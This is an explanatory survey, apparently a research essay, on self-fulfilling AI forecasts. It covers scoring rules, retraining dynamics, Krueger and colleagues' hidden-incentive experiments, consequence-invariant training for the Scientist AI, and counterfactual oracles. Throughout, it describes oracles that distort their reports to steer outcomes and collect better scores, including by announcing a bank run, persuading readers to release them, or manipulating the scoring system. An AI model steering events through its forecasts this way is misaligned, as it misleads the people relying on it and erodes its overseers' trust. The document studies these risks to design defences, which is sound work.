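For two outcomes, the designer can make the error as small as they want by choosing a rule whose stake is small compared with the rate at which it grows. An exponential function has this property everywhere. Oesterheld and colleagues use the stake e^(Kp), where the designer chooses K. Its growth rate is K times its size, so the error is at most the slope divided by K. With K = 25, the oracle in the launch example would report about 0.613, and the launch would succeed with probability 0.603.

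The drawback is that the rule penalizes misreports very unequally across probabilities. With K = 25, a small misreport lowers the expected score about 65 times as much near a probability of 2/3 as near 1/2. If a misreport near 0.1 cost one cent, the same misreport near 0.9 would cost nearly five million dollars. An AI trained on such a rule might learn to forecast well at high probabilities and badly at low ones, since errors at low probabilities would hardly affect its score. The paper proves that every proper rule that guarantees small errors, not just an exponential one, penalizes misreports far more at some probabilities than at others, and that the disparity grows exponentially as the permitted error shrinks.

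This rule also always gives the oracle a better score if the event happens, so the oracle would favour 0.9 among the bank run's three self-consistent answers. A mirror-image rule would favour 0.1, but that helps only if the designers know in advance which outcome they want.

With three or more outcomes, even this method fails. If a launch can flop, do modestly or become a hit, the possible forecasts fill a triangle. The expected score of a correct forecast forms a curved surface above it, with contour lines of equal score. Oesterheld and colleagues construct a reaction to the forecast in which moving the report sideways along a contour shifts the true probabilities toward values where a correct forecast would have a higher expected score. The false report then scores higher than any nearly accurate one. With only two outcomes, the possible forecasts form a line, so the report cannot move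 sideways.

The theorem shows that every rule leaves some error, which grows at least in proportion to the slope. The proven minimum is only about 0.013 times the slope when the slope is small. So the theorem excludes perfect rules for three outcomes, but a rule with errors far below those in the simulations might still exist.

Chan tried adding an audit that imposes an expected fine that grows with the square of the misreport. If the expected fine in the launch example is (p − 0.6)², the best report falls from 0.65 to about 0.617. A larger fine brings it closer to 0.6 but never all the way, because the fine for a very small misreport is less than the gain from influencing the event. Paying the forecaster a fixed salary and keeping the fine makes honesty best, since the salary gives no stake in the event. But the auditor would need to know how far the report was from the right answer, and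 Chan acknowledges that it is unclear how to impose such a fine on an algorithm.

Boeken and colleagues propose removing the uncertainty part of the penalty. A single outcome doesn't reveal how large that part is, but repeated outcomes after the same report allow an unbiased estimate. With two outcomes, x₁ and x₂, their formula for the Brier score reduces to

(x₁ − p)(x₂ − p)

If the company runs the same launch in two cities after one public report, and the two results are independent, the product of the two errors averages (p − f(p))². The oracle's expected penalty is 0 for a report of 0.6 and 0.0014 for 0.65, so the self-consistent answer, 0.6, is best. For the bank run, all three self-consistent answers would have an expected penalty of 0, so the oracle would no longer gain from announcing that a run is certain.

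This remedy is more promising than the exponential rule because it removes the reward for predictability instead of outweighing it. But it needs at least two independent outcomes for each report. Sales in the two cities would not be independent if a recession could hurt both. The average product would then include the covariance of the two results, a measure of how much they move together, and the oracle could again gain by steering if its report affected the covariance. Many of the most important forecasts also concern events that happen only once, such as the failure of a particular bank, so there is no second outcome to use.

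### What the oracle has to know

These calculations assume the oracle knows the reaction function. If it is unsure, it can average the possible functions, weighted by the probability it assigns to each, and treat the average as the real one. Oesterheld and colleagues use this averaging to cover uncertainty without changing their theory.

Suppose the oracle assigns equal probability to investors reacting as in the launch example and to investors ignoring the forecast, and that if they ignore it, the chance is 0.6 whatever the oracle reports. Averaging the two cases gives a chance of 0.525 + 0.125p, and the best report is about 0.617. The exaggeration is a third of what it was in the launch example, although the oracle's estimate of its influence has only halved.

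A forecaster that doesn't know which way its forecast will push the outcome can have no incentive to depart from the self-consistent answer. An election forecaster, for example, might think its forecast is as likely to move voters towards the underdog as towards the leader, and by the same amount. The two effects then cancel in the average function, so the forecaster does best by reporting the self-consistent answer.

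An oracle that overestimates its influence does worse than an honest one. If it believes that f(p) = 0.3 + 0.5p when the true probability of a successful launch is 0.45 + 0.25p, it will report 1. The launch then succeeds 70% of the time, and the oracle's expected penalty is 0.30, compared with 0.24 for an honest oracle. Experience could correct this mistake, but it could also teach the oracle to manipulate more accurately.

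An oracle that learned by trial and error would find large distortions long before small ones. In the original launch, the expected penalties for reporting 0.6 and 0.65 differ by only 0.00125, so the oracle would need about 80,000 launches with each report for the difference in average penalty to reach two standard errors. With the stronger reaction, the difference between reporting 0.6 and 1 is 0.04, and about 420 launches with each would be enough. An oracle with a good causal model of investors could work out both distortions without any trials. Oesterheld and colleagues also ask how much computing power an oracle would devote to improving its influence.

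Chan notes that real forecasters may also have to learn the underlying probabilities, so a scoring rule should reward learning as well as discourage manipulation. Choosing a rule is hard without a good model of f. Chan compares the quadratic, spherical and logarithmic rules numerically. When the event's chance moves towards the forecast, none of the three keeps reports closest to the truth in every case. When confident forecasts push the chance back towards 50%, the logarithmic rule does worst.

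The other assumption is that the oracle chooses reports to maximise its expected score. Scoring a system for accuracy doesn't guarantee this. Oesterheld and colleagues point out that some training methods treat each outcome as fixed when they adjust the forecast, so they don't reward influencing the outcome, while others reward whichever report earned the best score. A trained system may also pursue something other than the score its developers used.

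## Can training keep an oracle from steering through its answers?

An oracle that picks the report with the best expected score would say 0.65 for the launch, although 0.6 is the only probability that would still be accurate once announced. But training doesn't have to produce such an oracle. Developers can apply the same Brier penalty to the same kind of launch and end up with an oracle that reports 0.5, 0.6 or 0.65, depending on which outcomes it learns from and how training adjusts it in response.

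Most AI systems learn by gradient descent. After each example, the training program calculates how a small change in each of the network's internal settings would change the penalty, then adjusts the settings slightly to lower the penalty. To keep the arithmetic simple, suppose the oracle's only setting is the report it gives for launches of this kind.

### Three ways to learn from launches

Suppose the developers train on a fixed record of past launches whose outcomes nobody forecast. Half of them succeeded, so the gradient moves the report to 0.5 and leaves it there. The oracle's reports can't change the record, so the oracle can't lower its penalty by influencing a launch. But if the company publishes 0.5, 57.5% of its launches will succeed, and this error never appears in training.

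The developers could instead publish the oracle's reports and train on the launches that follow. Suppose each step moves the report a tenth of the way towards the outcome, counting success as 1 and failure as 0. From a report of 0.65, a success moves it up by 0.035 and a failure moves it down by 0.065. Since 61.25% of these launches succeed, the report falls by about 0.004 per launch on average. The report settles around 0.6, where the average movement is zero.

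A third method rewards the oracle for the accuracy of its published reports. The oracle varies its report at random, and training makes the reports that earned better scores more common. A report of 0.65 makes success slightly more likely than a report of 0.6, and this time the reward reflects that effect, so the report settles at 0.65.

The last two methods use the same penalty and the same launches. They differ in how they calculate the slope of the expected penalty, which is

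2(p − f(p)) + f′(p)(1 − 2p)

The first term moves the report towards the probability that results from giving that report. The second is the report's effect on the outcome, and f′(p) is the slope of the reaction function. Training on outcomes that have already happened leaves out the second term, because the calculation treats each outcome as a fixed number. For the launch, at a report of 0.6, the first term is zero and the second is −0.05, so the full slope favours a higher report. The two terms cancel at 0.65.

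| How the oracle learns | Where its report settles | Chance of success then |
|---|---|---|
| From old launches that nobody forecast | 0.5 | 0.575 |
| From outcomes that followed its reports, each treated as fixed | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| From the score that each published report earned | 0.65 | 0.6125 |

Developers can also leave out the second term deliberately, using an operation called a stop-gradient, which passes a number through unchanged but makes the training program treat its slope as zero. As Oesterheld and colleagues remark, no mathematical function behaves this way, so the stop-gradient is an instruction to the software. Here it would make the program treat f(p) as constant while calculating how to change p.

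The danger of steering arises when developers reward an oracle for answers they also publish. If they instead reward it for forecasting events that are already over, its reports can't affect the outcomes, so f′ is zero and all the reward is for accuracy.

### Where retraining settles

Machine-learning systems often go through the second kind of training without anyone planning it. The survey *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026) describes a cycle in which developers optimise a model, its release shifts the data, and they retrain on the shifted data.

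*Performative Prediction*, a 2020 paper by Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, calls a model performatively stable if it is the best model for the data that its own release produces. For a forecaster under a strictly proper scoring rule, the stable reports are exactly the self-consistent ones. A stable report doesn't necessarily have the lowest achievable penalty. At 0.6, the oracle can't do better by changing its report if the chance of success stays at 0.6, but it could do better by reporting 0.65 because that would also raise the chance.

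The simplest procedure is to retrain fully each time, which is known as repeated risk minimisation. Each new report is the success rate that followed the last one, so the launch forecasts approach 0.6. The 2020 paper proves that retraining converges if the penalty is smooth and curves upwards strongly enough, and if the data don't shift too sharply when the model changes. If any of these conditions fails, retraining may never converge.

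When there are several self-consistent reports, the starting point determines which one the oracle reaches. In the bank run example, a first report of 0.55 drifts down to 0.1, and a first report of 0.65 drifts up to 0.9. Oesterheld and colleagues suggest that this could be safer than direct reward, because the procedure doesn't choose the answer to serve any goal. An oracle that minimised its penalty would predict the run from either starting point. The drawback of the procedure is that an arbitrary starting point could determine whether the bank fails.

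Oesterheld and colleagues also compare retraining and direct reward to two different games. In both, one player chooses the report and the other tries to state the chance of success correctly. If they move at the same time, the report must be self-consistent for neither player to gain by changing their own choice. If the reporter moves first and knows that the other player will respond, its best choice is the report that maximises the score.

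A third result concerns regret, which is how much better an adviser would have done than the oracle. The adviser sees each report before the launch but not the outcome, and the company publishes only the oracle's number. If the oracle always reports 0.65, the adviser can say 0.6125 and get a penalty about 0.0014 lower per launch. Oesterheld and colleagues prove that, under mild conditions, the oracle's average regret goes to zero if and only if its average error does. Even then, the reports may keep moving between different self-consistent answers without converging.

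This result depends on judging the adviser by the launches that followed the oracle's reports. Other researchers compare the oracle's score with the score the adviser would have earned if its own reports had been published. An oracle that always says 0.6 would then have a regret of 0.00125 per launch, because publishing 0.65 would have scored better. So "no-regret learning" can mean training towards either 0.6 or 0.65, and a developer who borrows an algorithm from this literature needs to check which kind of regret it minimises.

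Prediction markets can also weaken the incentive to steer. In Oesterheld and colleagues' model, each trader submits a forecast, the public sees the average weighted by the traders' capital, and each trader receives a separate score under a proper scoring rule. A trader with a tenth of the capital takes the full scoring penalty for a false forecast but has only a tenth of the influence on the public average. In the launch example, a single trader would report 0.65, ten equal traders would report about 0.603, and a hundred would report about 0.6003.

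The model assumes that all the traders know the reaction function and act independently. A single very rich trader could still distort the average. Ten copies of one oracle might not help much, because if each copy expects the others to report whatever it reports, it will behave as though it controls the whole market, and the answer goes back to 0.65.

### How the incentive can come back

A stop-gradient blocks the training signal only along the path where it is applied. Oesterheld and colleagues list several common methods that restore the term it removes. One is policy gradients, reinforcement-learning methods that make an action more likely when it earned more reward. Another is to learn the average score that follows each report and give the report with the highest average. A third is to run many versions of a training procedure and keep those whose forecasts scored best, even if each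 version used a stop-gradient.

Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020) tested that last possibility in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift*. They call an incentive hidden when a learner could do better by influencing its future data but behaves as though it couldn't. They looked for changes in training that would make the learner act on the incentive.

In their first test, a learner predicts two random numbers that both average zero, so the best honest prediction is zero for each. But if the learner predicts more than 0.5 for one of them, the other will be exactly zero in the next round. Predicting that high adds at least 0.25 to the expected squared error in the current round, but makes one of the next round's numbers perfectly predictable. The second test is a prisoner's dilemma that a learner plays against its own previous move. Defecting earns half a point more in the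 current round but a full point less in the next. The researchers set the learner to optimize only for the current round, so it should defect.

Learners using ordinary gradient methods passed both tests. The researchers then added population-based training, which runs many learners side by side and regularly replaces the worst 20% with copies of the best 20%. With this addition, learners often gave up accuracy or reward in the current round to make the next one easier. Failures were more common with large populations and frequent replacement. The gradient still rewarded only the current round, but the replacement step kept whichever learners had done well, including those that benefited from their own earlier influence.

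One learner failed even without a replacement step. It used Q-learning, which keeps an estimate of the reward for each action, and in three of five runs it kept cooperating 80–90% of the time. Because it usually repeated its previous move, it recorded cooperation alongside the higher rewards that earlier cooperation had caused. It then made the barometer mistake of crediting its current action for a good situation that the action was only evidence of.

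Krueger and colleagues proposed context swapping as a remedy, which moves learners between copies of the environment so that when one learner makes the next round easier, another gets the benefit. This mostly worked in the two tests, though cooperation still reached 20% with ten learners and replacement after every round. Context swapping didn't work in a simulated news service, where recommenders with population-based training became accurate sooner and also changed users' interests faster and further. The extra change appeared only in recommenders that were more than 60% accurate. The models were very small and the settings artificial, so the results establish a mechanism but are weak evidence of how often it operates in large systems.

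A limited search found no experiments from 2025 or 2026 on whether language-model forecasters take account of their own influence. The closest evidence comes from *Strangers to Themselves* (2026), which compared models' predictions about their own behaviour with what they did across nine evaluations. The correlation was 0.04, rising to 0.24 when the models saw the exact test items. Their predictions about "capable AI agents in general" matched their own behaviour just as well, with a correlation of 0.28. Training a model on its own record improved some narrow predictions but also changed the behaviour it was predicting.

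These results suggest that a language model would have trouble predicting its own report. But they are weak evidence against steering, because reward could train an oracle to exaggerate even if it couldn't describe what it was doing. The oracle could also evaluate hypothetical reports without predicting which one it would give.

### What consequence-invariance forbids

Bengio and colleagues require that training for the Scientist AI never reward, penalise, rank or select a Predictor because of what releasing its answers does, has done or is expected to do. This requirement applies to the training objective, the rule for updating the network, and the rule for choosing which version to keep. Training compares the Predictor with a target that depends only on a fixed dataset and a prior, which is a starting set of probabilities for different theories of the world.

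The Predictor can still learn to predict what a release would lead to. But training can't favour a Predictor on the grounds that the launch would go better, or become easier to predict, after the release.

The ban on choosing versions by their results rules out a practice that looks like good engineering. Developers save many versions of a network during training, called checkpoints, and might release several for a month and keep the one with the best forecasts. In the bank run example, a checkpoint that announces a run has an expected penalty of 0.054, and one that reports a self-consistent 0.1 has a penalty of 0.09. The developers would tend to keep the first, and would have selected for bank runs without passing any gradient through the banks. Bengio and colleagues therefore allow developers to compare checkpoints only on the fixed data. This means developers can't base the choice on performance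 in real use, which is usually the most convincing evidence of quality.

The paper also defines the requirement mathematically, using symmetry. Some rearrangements of possible futures leave the past and the prior probabilities unchanged, such as swapping heads and tails for a future coin flip. Training is consequence-invariant if it treats two Predictors alike whenever such a rearrangement turns one into the other.

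In one of the paper's examples, a marker moves one step left or right on a number line. The chance of a step to the right equals the probability the system released, limited to between 1/4 and 3/4. Any report in this range makes itself true, so requiring accuracy doesn't constrain which one the system chooses. A steering system could keep the marker near +5 by reporting 3/4 whenever it was to the left of +5 and 1/4 whenever it was to the right.

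Swapping left and right rearranges the futures without changing their prior probabilities. A Predictor with this symmetry that leans right at −3 must lean left by the same amount at +3. The steering system leans right at both places, so it lacks the symmetry. But a system that steered the marker towards 0 would have it, because that behaviour is its own mirror image. Bengio and colleagues acknowledge this gap, and say that the formal requirement is hard to test from the outside and that its exact relation to the plain-language one has yet to be worked out.

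### The bound on dangerous Predictors

Training that doesn't reward steering might still produce a Predictor that steers. LawZero's plain-language account says that without such a reward, the Predictor never has any reason to change its predictions to serve a later goal. The paper claims only that training contains no direct signal for finding one that steers, and then tries to limit the chance of finding one by accident.

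The paper calls a Predictor dangerous if using it behind the guardrail would raise the log-odds of a specified harm by more than a set limit, compared with never releasing anything. (Log-odds are the logarithm of the chance that something happens divided by the chance that it doesn't.) The ideal target, not the trained network, supplies the probabilities for this comparison. The theorem then sorts Predictors into bands with nearly equal training loss and says that, at every step of training,

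chance of a dangerous Predictor ≤ C × R

R is the largest share of dangerous Predictors in any band when the network's settings are still random. C is the largest factor by which training multiplies that share in any band. If at most one Predictor in a billion is dangerous in each band and training raises this share by at most a factor of 1,000, the chance that training produces a dangerous Predictor is at most one in a million. The proof is short because a share that is small in every band is also small overall. The hard part is showing that R and C are small, and according to the paper, neither can be computed directly in practice.

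Bengio and colleagues argue that R is small because serious harm needs many errors that fit together. They imagine a Predictor that guards a mental-health chatbot and would have to approve 100 harmful turns for each of 100 users to cause serious harm. If one Predictor in 100 makes each error, and the errors are independent, one in 10^20,000 makes all 10,000. They offer this as an illustration, and their theorem doesn't assume independence.

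But I think this argument depends heavily on the errors being independent. One network answers all 10,000 questions, so a single learned mistake could produce every error at once. If one Predictor in 100 treats a certain kind of flattery as harmless, R could be close to 1%. The argument is also weaker for harms that one report could cause, since a single badly wrong guardrail estimate might be enough to release a forecast that starts a bank run.

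The case for a small C is that training responds only to features such as loss and gradients, which don't directly record whether a Predictor is dangerous. Dangerous Predictors could still share some feature that training favours. The paper proposes checking whether such features predict membership of groups that stand in for the dangerous ones, and searching for dangerous Predictors within narrow ranges of loss. The search could refute the claim that R is small if it found many, but it couldn't prove the claim.

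The bound also depends on other assumptions. Even with the ideal probabilities, the guardrail has to keep total risk below the limit, since small risks from many releases could add up. The prior and the data must not have been chosen to cause harm, and the data must contain enough information to recognise the relevant dangers. The bound covers only one Predictor at a time, and Bengio and colleagues leave interactions between several Predictors to later work.

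### Could a goal arise inside the network?

A network trained only to predict might develop an inner optimiser, an internal process that searches for outputs that achieve some goal. *Joint Scoring Rules* describes two ways this could lead to steering even without a gradient through the outcomes. The network may learn to search among possible predictions for the one with the best expected score. Or a network trained only on historical data may detect, once in use, that it can now influence events.

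The second possibility shows a limit of the fixed record. For every event that is already over, "report the true chance" and "report whatever will score best" lead to the same answer. The two rules give different answers only when people read the report. Training on a record of finished events that nobody forecast therefore can't distinguish which rule a network has learned, and a capable network wouldn't need past examples of self-fulfilling forecasts to work out that they are possible.

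The Scientist AI's structure makes this kind of steering harder. Separate code looks for a self-consistent number, so the Predictor could get 0.65 released only by misstating the reaction function. It would have to give a 65% chance of success after a release of 0.65, when the correct figure is 61.25%, and also give a wrong figure for a release of 0.6, so that the code doesn't find that 0.6 is self-consistent. If training includes enough questions about the effects of releases, with good evidence for the answers, these errors raise the loss.

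Bengio and colleagues give a similar reply to the objection. They argue that a dangerous pattern of errors, whatever its source, has to be rare within its loss band, and that training does not directly help to find it. Part of the system, the Explainer, proposes reasons for a prediction in ordinary language, and the Predictor estimates whether each reason is true. A hidden strategy would have to appear in those reasons or contradict them. The Predictor also keeps no memory between queries, which makes a long plan harder to carry out.

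They concede that a network could hold beliefs that it never puts into words. The lack of memory also protects only partly, because the same settings answer every query and could produce coordinated answers without any record of earlier ones. The reply depends most on the training questions. If few of them resemble the questions that matter in use, a network can answer questions of that kind falsely and barely raise its training loss.

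### Later training runs, developers and customers

The dataset is fixed during one training run, but developers may add the observed effects of earlier releases before a later run. Bengio and colleagues reply that each run still trains the oracle on records it can't alter, so the current run doesn't reward it for having influenced those records or for trying to shape future data. They don't analyse where a long series of runs would lead.

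The launch example suggests that repeated training need not lead to steering in simple cases. If each new Predictor learns how people reacted to past releases, its estimate of the reaction function improves, and the code that uses the estimate finds 0.6. A cruder system that released the latest success rate would also approach 0.6 through ordinary retraining. Neither process pushes the report towards 0.65. But retraining could still move the report for a bank towards 0.1 or 0.9, depending on where the first reports happened to fall, and each new dataset would then contain outcomes that earlier reports had influenced.

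That conclusion changes if the developers use the scores of the last system's published forecasts to decide what to carry into the next run. Their selection then has the same role as the replacement step in Krueger and colleagues' experiments. Bengio and colleagues' requirement explicitly prohibits selecting checkpoints this way. Choices between whole designs, research teams or companies are harder to police, because people make them over years and for many reasons.

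Customers can apply the same pressure without knowing it. Suppose they compare two oracles by average Brier penalty when investors respond strongly. The oracle that calls success certain averages 0.20, and the one that honestly reports 0.6 averages 0.24. Customers would move to the first, even though 20% of the launches it calls certain to succeed fail. Comparing its forecasts with how often the launches succeeded would quickly reveal this exaggeration, but a steering oracle whose forecasts nearly matched the resulting success rates would also pass that check.

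The paper's main concern about competition is that systems which search, experiment and use tools will outperform one that only predicts. It responds that separate, audited code can do those things while the Predictor stays unchanged. That addresses whether a Scientist AI could be useful enough to compete, but a market could still reward forecasters for outcomes that their own forecasts helped bring about.

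## Does it help to ask what would happen if nobody read the answer?

An oracle can gain from influencing an event only if its score depends on what happens after people read its answer. Armstrong and O'Rourke remove that dependence with a design they call the counterfactual oracle, which receives a score only when nobody has read the answer.

### Paying only for unread answers

Suppose the company uses this design for its launches and erases 1% of the reports. Each launch then goes as follows.

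1. The company asks for the chance of success, and the oracle gives a report.
2. A random draw decides whether to erase the report.
3. If the report survives, the oracle shuts down with a reward of zero, and only then do people read the report.
4. If the draw erases the report, no human ever sees it. An automatic system keeps a copy, waits for the launch, and rewards the oracle according to a proper scoring rule.

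Armstrong and O'Rourke write the reward as

R = I_E × S(F, o)

where o is the oracle's output, F is the quantity it has to predict, and S is the scoring rule. I_E is 1 if the erasure E happens and 0 if it doesn't. The expected reward is therefore the probability of erasure times the expected score given erasure. The oracle can't change the probability of erasure, because the draw is random. It can't change F after an erasure either, because nobody has read o. This restores the sealed envelope that makes honesty pay, and the best output is E(F | E), the expected value of F given that nobody reads the answer.

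For the launch, F is 1 for success and 0 for failure, so the best report is 0.5. If S is 1 minus the Brier penalty, a report of 0.5 has an expected reward of 0.0075, compared with about 0.0073 for a report of 0.65. Reporting 0.65 would still make success more likely whenever people read it, but the reward is zero in those cases. For the same reason, the oracle would earn no reward from persuading its readers to release it. This assumes that the oracle can't manipulate the automatic scoring system and that it answers before it knows the result of the draw. If it knew that people would read the report, it would have no reason to be accurate.

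Everitt, Ortega and colleagues (2019), in *Understanding Agent Incentives using Causal Influence Diagrams*, analyse the design with a separate causal diagram for each result of the draw. In the diagram where people read the answer, no arrow leads to the reward, and in the one where nobody reads it, no arrow leads from the answer to the world. The oracle therefore has an incentive to influence the world only when it is unable to do so.

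But people read 99% of the reports, and a report of 0.5 raises the chance of success to 0.575. Removing the incentive to steer has therefore made the forecast less accurate, because the report is now 7.5 percentage points too low, while the score-maximising report of 0.65 was less than 4 points too high.

More training doesn't help. In their experiment on company profits, Armstrong and O'Rourke trained a small neural network using only erased episodes. Its error fell to zero in those episodes, but not when people heard the forecast.

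### The wrong world

Heitzig objects that the unread answer describes the wrong world for anyone who reads it, which is a good reason not to use 0.5 as a forecast. But a question with a false premise can still be useful, because people choosing between two actions always ask what would happen under at least one that they won't take.

In the flood barrier example, the city closes the barrier only if the forecast chance of a flood is above 0.5. A counterfactual oracle would report 1, because the barrier stays open if nobody reads a forecast. The city reads this, closes the barrier and stays dry. The forecast is then as wrong as it could be, but it gave the city the warning it needed. The city could also ask how much damage the flood would do without a warning, and compare the answer, say $40 million, with the cost of closing the barrier. *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* (2021) makes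 the general point that people who ask about future risks want predictions that prevent themselves from coming true.

The same choice between numbers arises with medical risk scores. In *Holdout sets for safe predictive model updating*, Haidar-Wehbe, Emerson and colleagues (2022) consider a patient whose risk is 50% without treatment and 10% with full treatment, and a doctor who treats in proportion to the risk score. A score of 30% could then be self-consistent, because it leads to mild treatment that leaves the risk at 30%. But the patient would be better off with a score of 50%, because the doctor would treat more. If the effect of treatment is proportional to the amount given, the risk would then fall to about 17%.

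According to *Results of $1,000 Oracle contest!*, the best suggestions for using a counterfactual oracle had it report what people would have achieved if they had done some difficult work themselves. For example, a company could ask what report its engineers would write after a year of study. If the draw erases the answer, the engineers do the study and the automatic system compares the two reports. If it doesn't, the company reads the oracle's version and saves a year. The company wants to know what would happen if nobody read the answer, since an answer influenced by its own publication would no longer be the engineers' work.

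Even for the launch, 0.5 is a useful starting point. If the company keeps the report private and responds only by buying more advertising, it can estimate the effect of the advertising and add it to 0.5, and it may know more about its own plans than the oracle does. This is harder if thousands of investors read the report, because the company then needs the reaction function, and the erased episodes contain no information about it. Heitzig also keeps the baseline, but as the start of an answer that is a set of probabilities.

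### What the erasures cost

With an erasure rate of 1%, the oracle learns from 10 of every 1,000 launches. To estimate the baseline with a standard error of 5 percentage points, it needs about 100 erased launches, which takes 10,000 launches in all. An erasure rate of 10% would cut this to 1,000 launches. Either way, about 100 launches go ahead without a forecast. Since a report of 0.5 would have raised the chance of success by 7.5 points, the company loses seven or eight successful launches.

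Erasing a flood warning is much more expensive. If 1% of warnings were erased, one threatened flood in a hundred would happen, at an average cost of $400,000 per threat. No city would agree to this. Designers would probably erase only answers whose loss would do little harm, so the oracle would have to generalise from low-stakes questions to high-stakes ones.

The erasures also have to be followed by a result that a machine can check. Armstrong and O'Rourke give the example of asking whether a medical treatment will work. The answer is informative only if somebody tests the treatment after an erasure and the scoring system receives the result.

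Old records of launches that nobody forecast are an easier source of outcomes unaffected by a forecast. But markets change, and once most companies use oracles, few new launches will go without a forecast. *Counterfactual oversight vs. training data* recommends collecting training data throughout a system's use for this reason. The title of a forum post by Dai (2019), *Counterfactual Oracles = online supervised learning with random selection of training episodes*, describes the design in the same terms. The erased episodes are the training data, and the random draw continues to supply new ones.

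Hospitals already have a version of this problem. If doctors use a risk score to choose which patients to treat, and those patients become healthier, a new score fitted to their records will underestimate the danger. Haidar-Wehbe and colleagues propose a holdout set, a random group of patients for whom nobody calculates a score. Doctors treat this group as they normally would without a score, so some will miss a treatment that the score would have prompted. Records of patients who had a score but no treatment can't replace the holdout set, because doctors who saw the score may have had reasons for leaving them untreated.

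The paper proves that the total loss can grow as slowly as the two-thirds power of the population. Holding out n patients causes a loss proportional to n. The new score's typical error is proportional to 1/√n and affects the rest of the population, N, which adds a loss proportional to N/√n. The total is smallest when n is proportional to N^(2/3). A population a thousand times larger therefore needs only a hundred times as many held-out patients, so each person's chance of being held out falls by a factor of ten. Haidar-Wehbe and colleagues argue that holding no one out can be unethical, because the score then becomes inaccurate for everyone.

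### Erasing the answer only in the question

A user could instead keep every answer and ask the oracle to suppose that nobody reads it. Heitzig credits this idea partly to *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2024), but that paper proposes a different safeguard. That safeguard estimates the chance of harm under a pessimistic theory that is still plausible given the data, and blocks an action if the chance is too high. The idea does appear in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, which suggests asking for the probability of an event as if the system's output were immediately deleted.

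Asking what would happen if nobody read the answer doesn't require withholding any answers, but it brings back the division by zero if the system's data imply that people always read them. In response, the paper proposes having a second instance of the system judge whether releasing the answer would do harm, without changing the answer. This check could catch a dangerous answer, but it wouldn't correct an arbitrary one.

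*Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* builds the supposition into the oracle instead of the question. The oracle chooses the answer that would be most accurate in an imagined world where people always see a blank screen. Its records contain no blank screens, so the paper suggests using occasions when people received an answer to some other question, which gave them no information about the present one. For the launch, these would be times when investors read a weather forecast. This seems reasonable as long as the investors weren't waiting for a launch forecast that failed to appear.

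A further problem with language models is that a prompt conditions the model on an observation, such as a piece of text, and not on a fact about the world (Hubinger, Jermyn and colleagues, 2023, *Conditioning Predictive Models*). If the prompt says that nobody will read the answer, the model predicts what tends to follow that sentence. People may well write that sentence in a test and then read the answer.

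Learning that its answer was deleted can also give a system evidence about the subject. In LawZero's design, the Scaffold withholds answers that seem likely to cause harm, so a system told that its answer was never released might infer that the subject was dangerous. It could not infer this if told that the answer was erased at random. A hypothetical erasure, like a hypothetical report, must be treated as an intervention, which gives no evidence about its causes.

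Bengio and colleagues say that earlier work on disconnecting an oracle from the effects of its answers inspired them, but they rely on consequence-invariant training for safety.

### Other answers that people still read

If the draw erases the company's forecast, the obvious next step is to ask another oracle, so erasing one answer doesn't create a world without oracles. Armstrong and O'Rourke warn against asking a second oracle because the first may anticipate it. The company wants E(F | E₁, E₂), the expected outcome if nobody reads either answer. But the first oracle is scored whenever its own answer is erased, whether or not anyone reads the second, so it reports E(F | E₁).

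Suppose the company always turns to a second counterfactual oracle after an erasure, and each oracle has an erasure rate of 1%. The second earns a score only when both answers disappear, so it reports 0.5. When the first answer disappears, people read that 0.5 in 99% of cases, and the chance of success is then 0.575. The first oracle therefore reports

0.01 × 0.5 + 0.99 × 0.575 ≈ 0.574

This is an improvement for the launch. The first oracle's report already includes the effect of reading a forecast of 0.5, and its report would approach 0.6 with more oracles in the chain. The chain also does no harm when the launch would succeed unless somebody forecasts failure, because every oracle then forecasts success.

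A bank run shows how chaining can go wrong. In the earlier example, the self-consistent answers were 0.1, 0.6 and 0.9. If the chance of a run is 0.65 without a forecast, a single counterfactual oracle reports 0.65, which raises the chance to 0.66. In a chain of ten, the last oracle also reports 0.65, but each earlier one predicts what happens when depositors read the next one's report. The first reports about 0.80, which raises the chance of a run to 0.82. The chain therefore moves the chance much of the way to the self-fulfilling answer of 0.9, even though no oracle in it gains anything from its own influence.

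Chaining also slows training. With two oracles, the second learns from only one launch in 10,000. If the company wants to go without an answer less often, it could use a single oracle with an erasure rate of one in 10,000. That oracle would learn just as slowly, but it would report 0.5.

The same thing can happen without a deliberate chain. Suppose ten newspapers each run a counterfactual oracle on the same bank, with separate random draws. When one newspaper's draw erases its forecast, depositors almost always still have the other nine. Each oracle therefore learns from outcomes that the others' forecasts influenced, and repeated retraining could push all ten towards 0.1 or 0.9. A shared draw that erased all ten forecasts at once would prevent this, but the newspapers would have to cooperate, and depositors would occasionally have no forecast.

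Questions about distant events are harder still. If someone asks about house prices in ten years and the draw erases the answer, people will still read the oracle's other answers about interest rates, construction and migration, and those answers will affect house prices. If one system gives all the answers and chooses them to maximize its total score, it could use later answers to make its erased forecast come true.

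Armstrong and O'Rourke's rule for asking several questions in turn would prevent this. They start a new oracle only after the previous one has finished. An oracle finishes at once if people read its answer, but if the answer is erased, it finishes only when the outcome is known. For the question about house prices, that would mean waiting ten years before asking an oracle anything else.

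## Does it help to ask about each response people might make?

The city with the flood barrier needed two forecasts, one for an open barrier and one for a closed one. An oracle can give both if asked for a conditional forecast, which is a set with one forecast for each action people might take. Climate scientists already publish such sets. Boeken and colleagues cite projections of global temperature for several scenarios of future air pollution. Reading the projections may change how much people pollute, but it doesn't change whether the projection for heavy pollution is correct.

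Their worked example is a Covid forecast. Suppose policy makers impose social distancing whenever the forecast chance of a large outbreak is above one half. In this simplified world, an outbreak is certain without distancing and impossible with it, so any one probability the forecast gives is wrong, as in the flood example.

Now the oracle gives a pair of forecasts, 1 without distancing and 0 with it. The policy makers compare them and choose distancing, and the outbreak doesn't happen, as the oracle forecast for that choice. The other forecast is correct too, although nobody will see it tested. (Forecasters can also avoid the problem by looking only a short way ahead. Boeken and colleagues mention a study in Germany and Poland that kept to horizons too brief for new health measures to matter much.)

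The pair of forecasts works because the report affects the outbreak only through what the policy makers do. Given a particular action, changing the report doesn't change the probability of an outbreak. If the oracle had wrongly given 0.3 for an outbreak without distancing, the true probability would still have been 1. Each forecast therefore has one right answer, and there is no need to search for a self-consistent one.

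### When the action separates the report from the outcome

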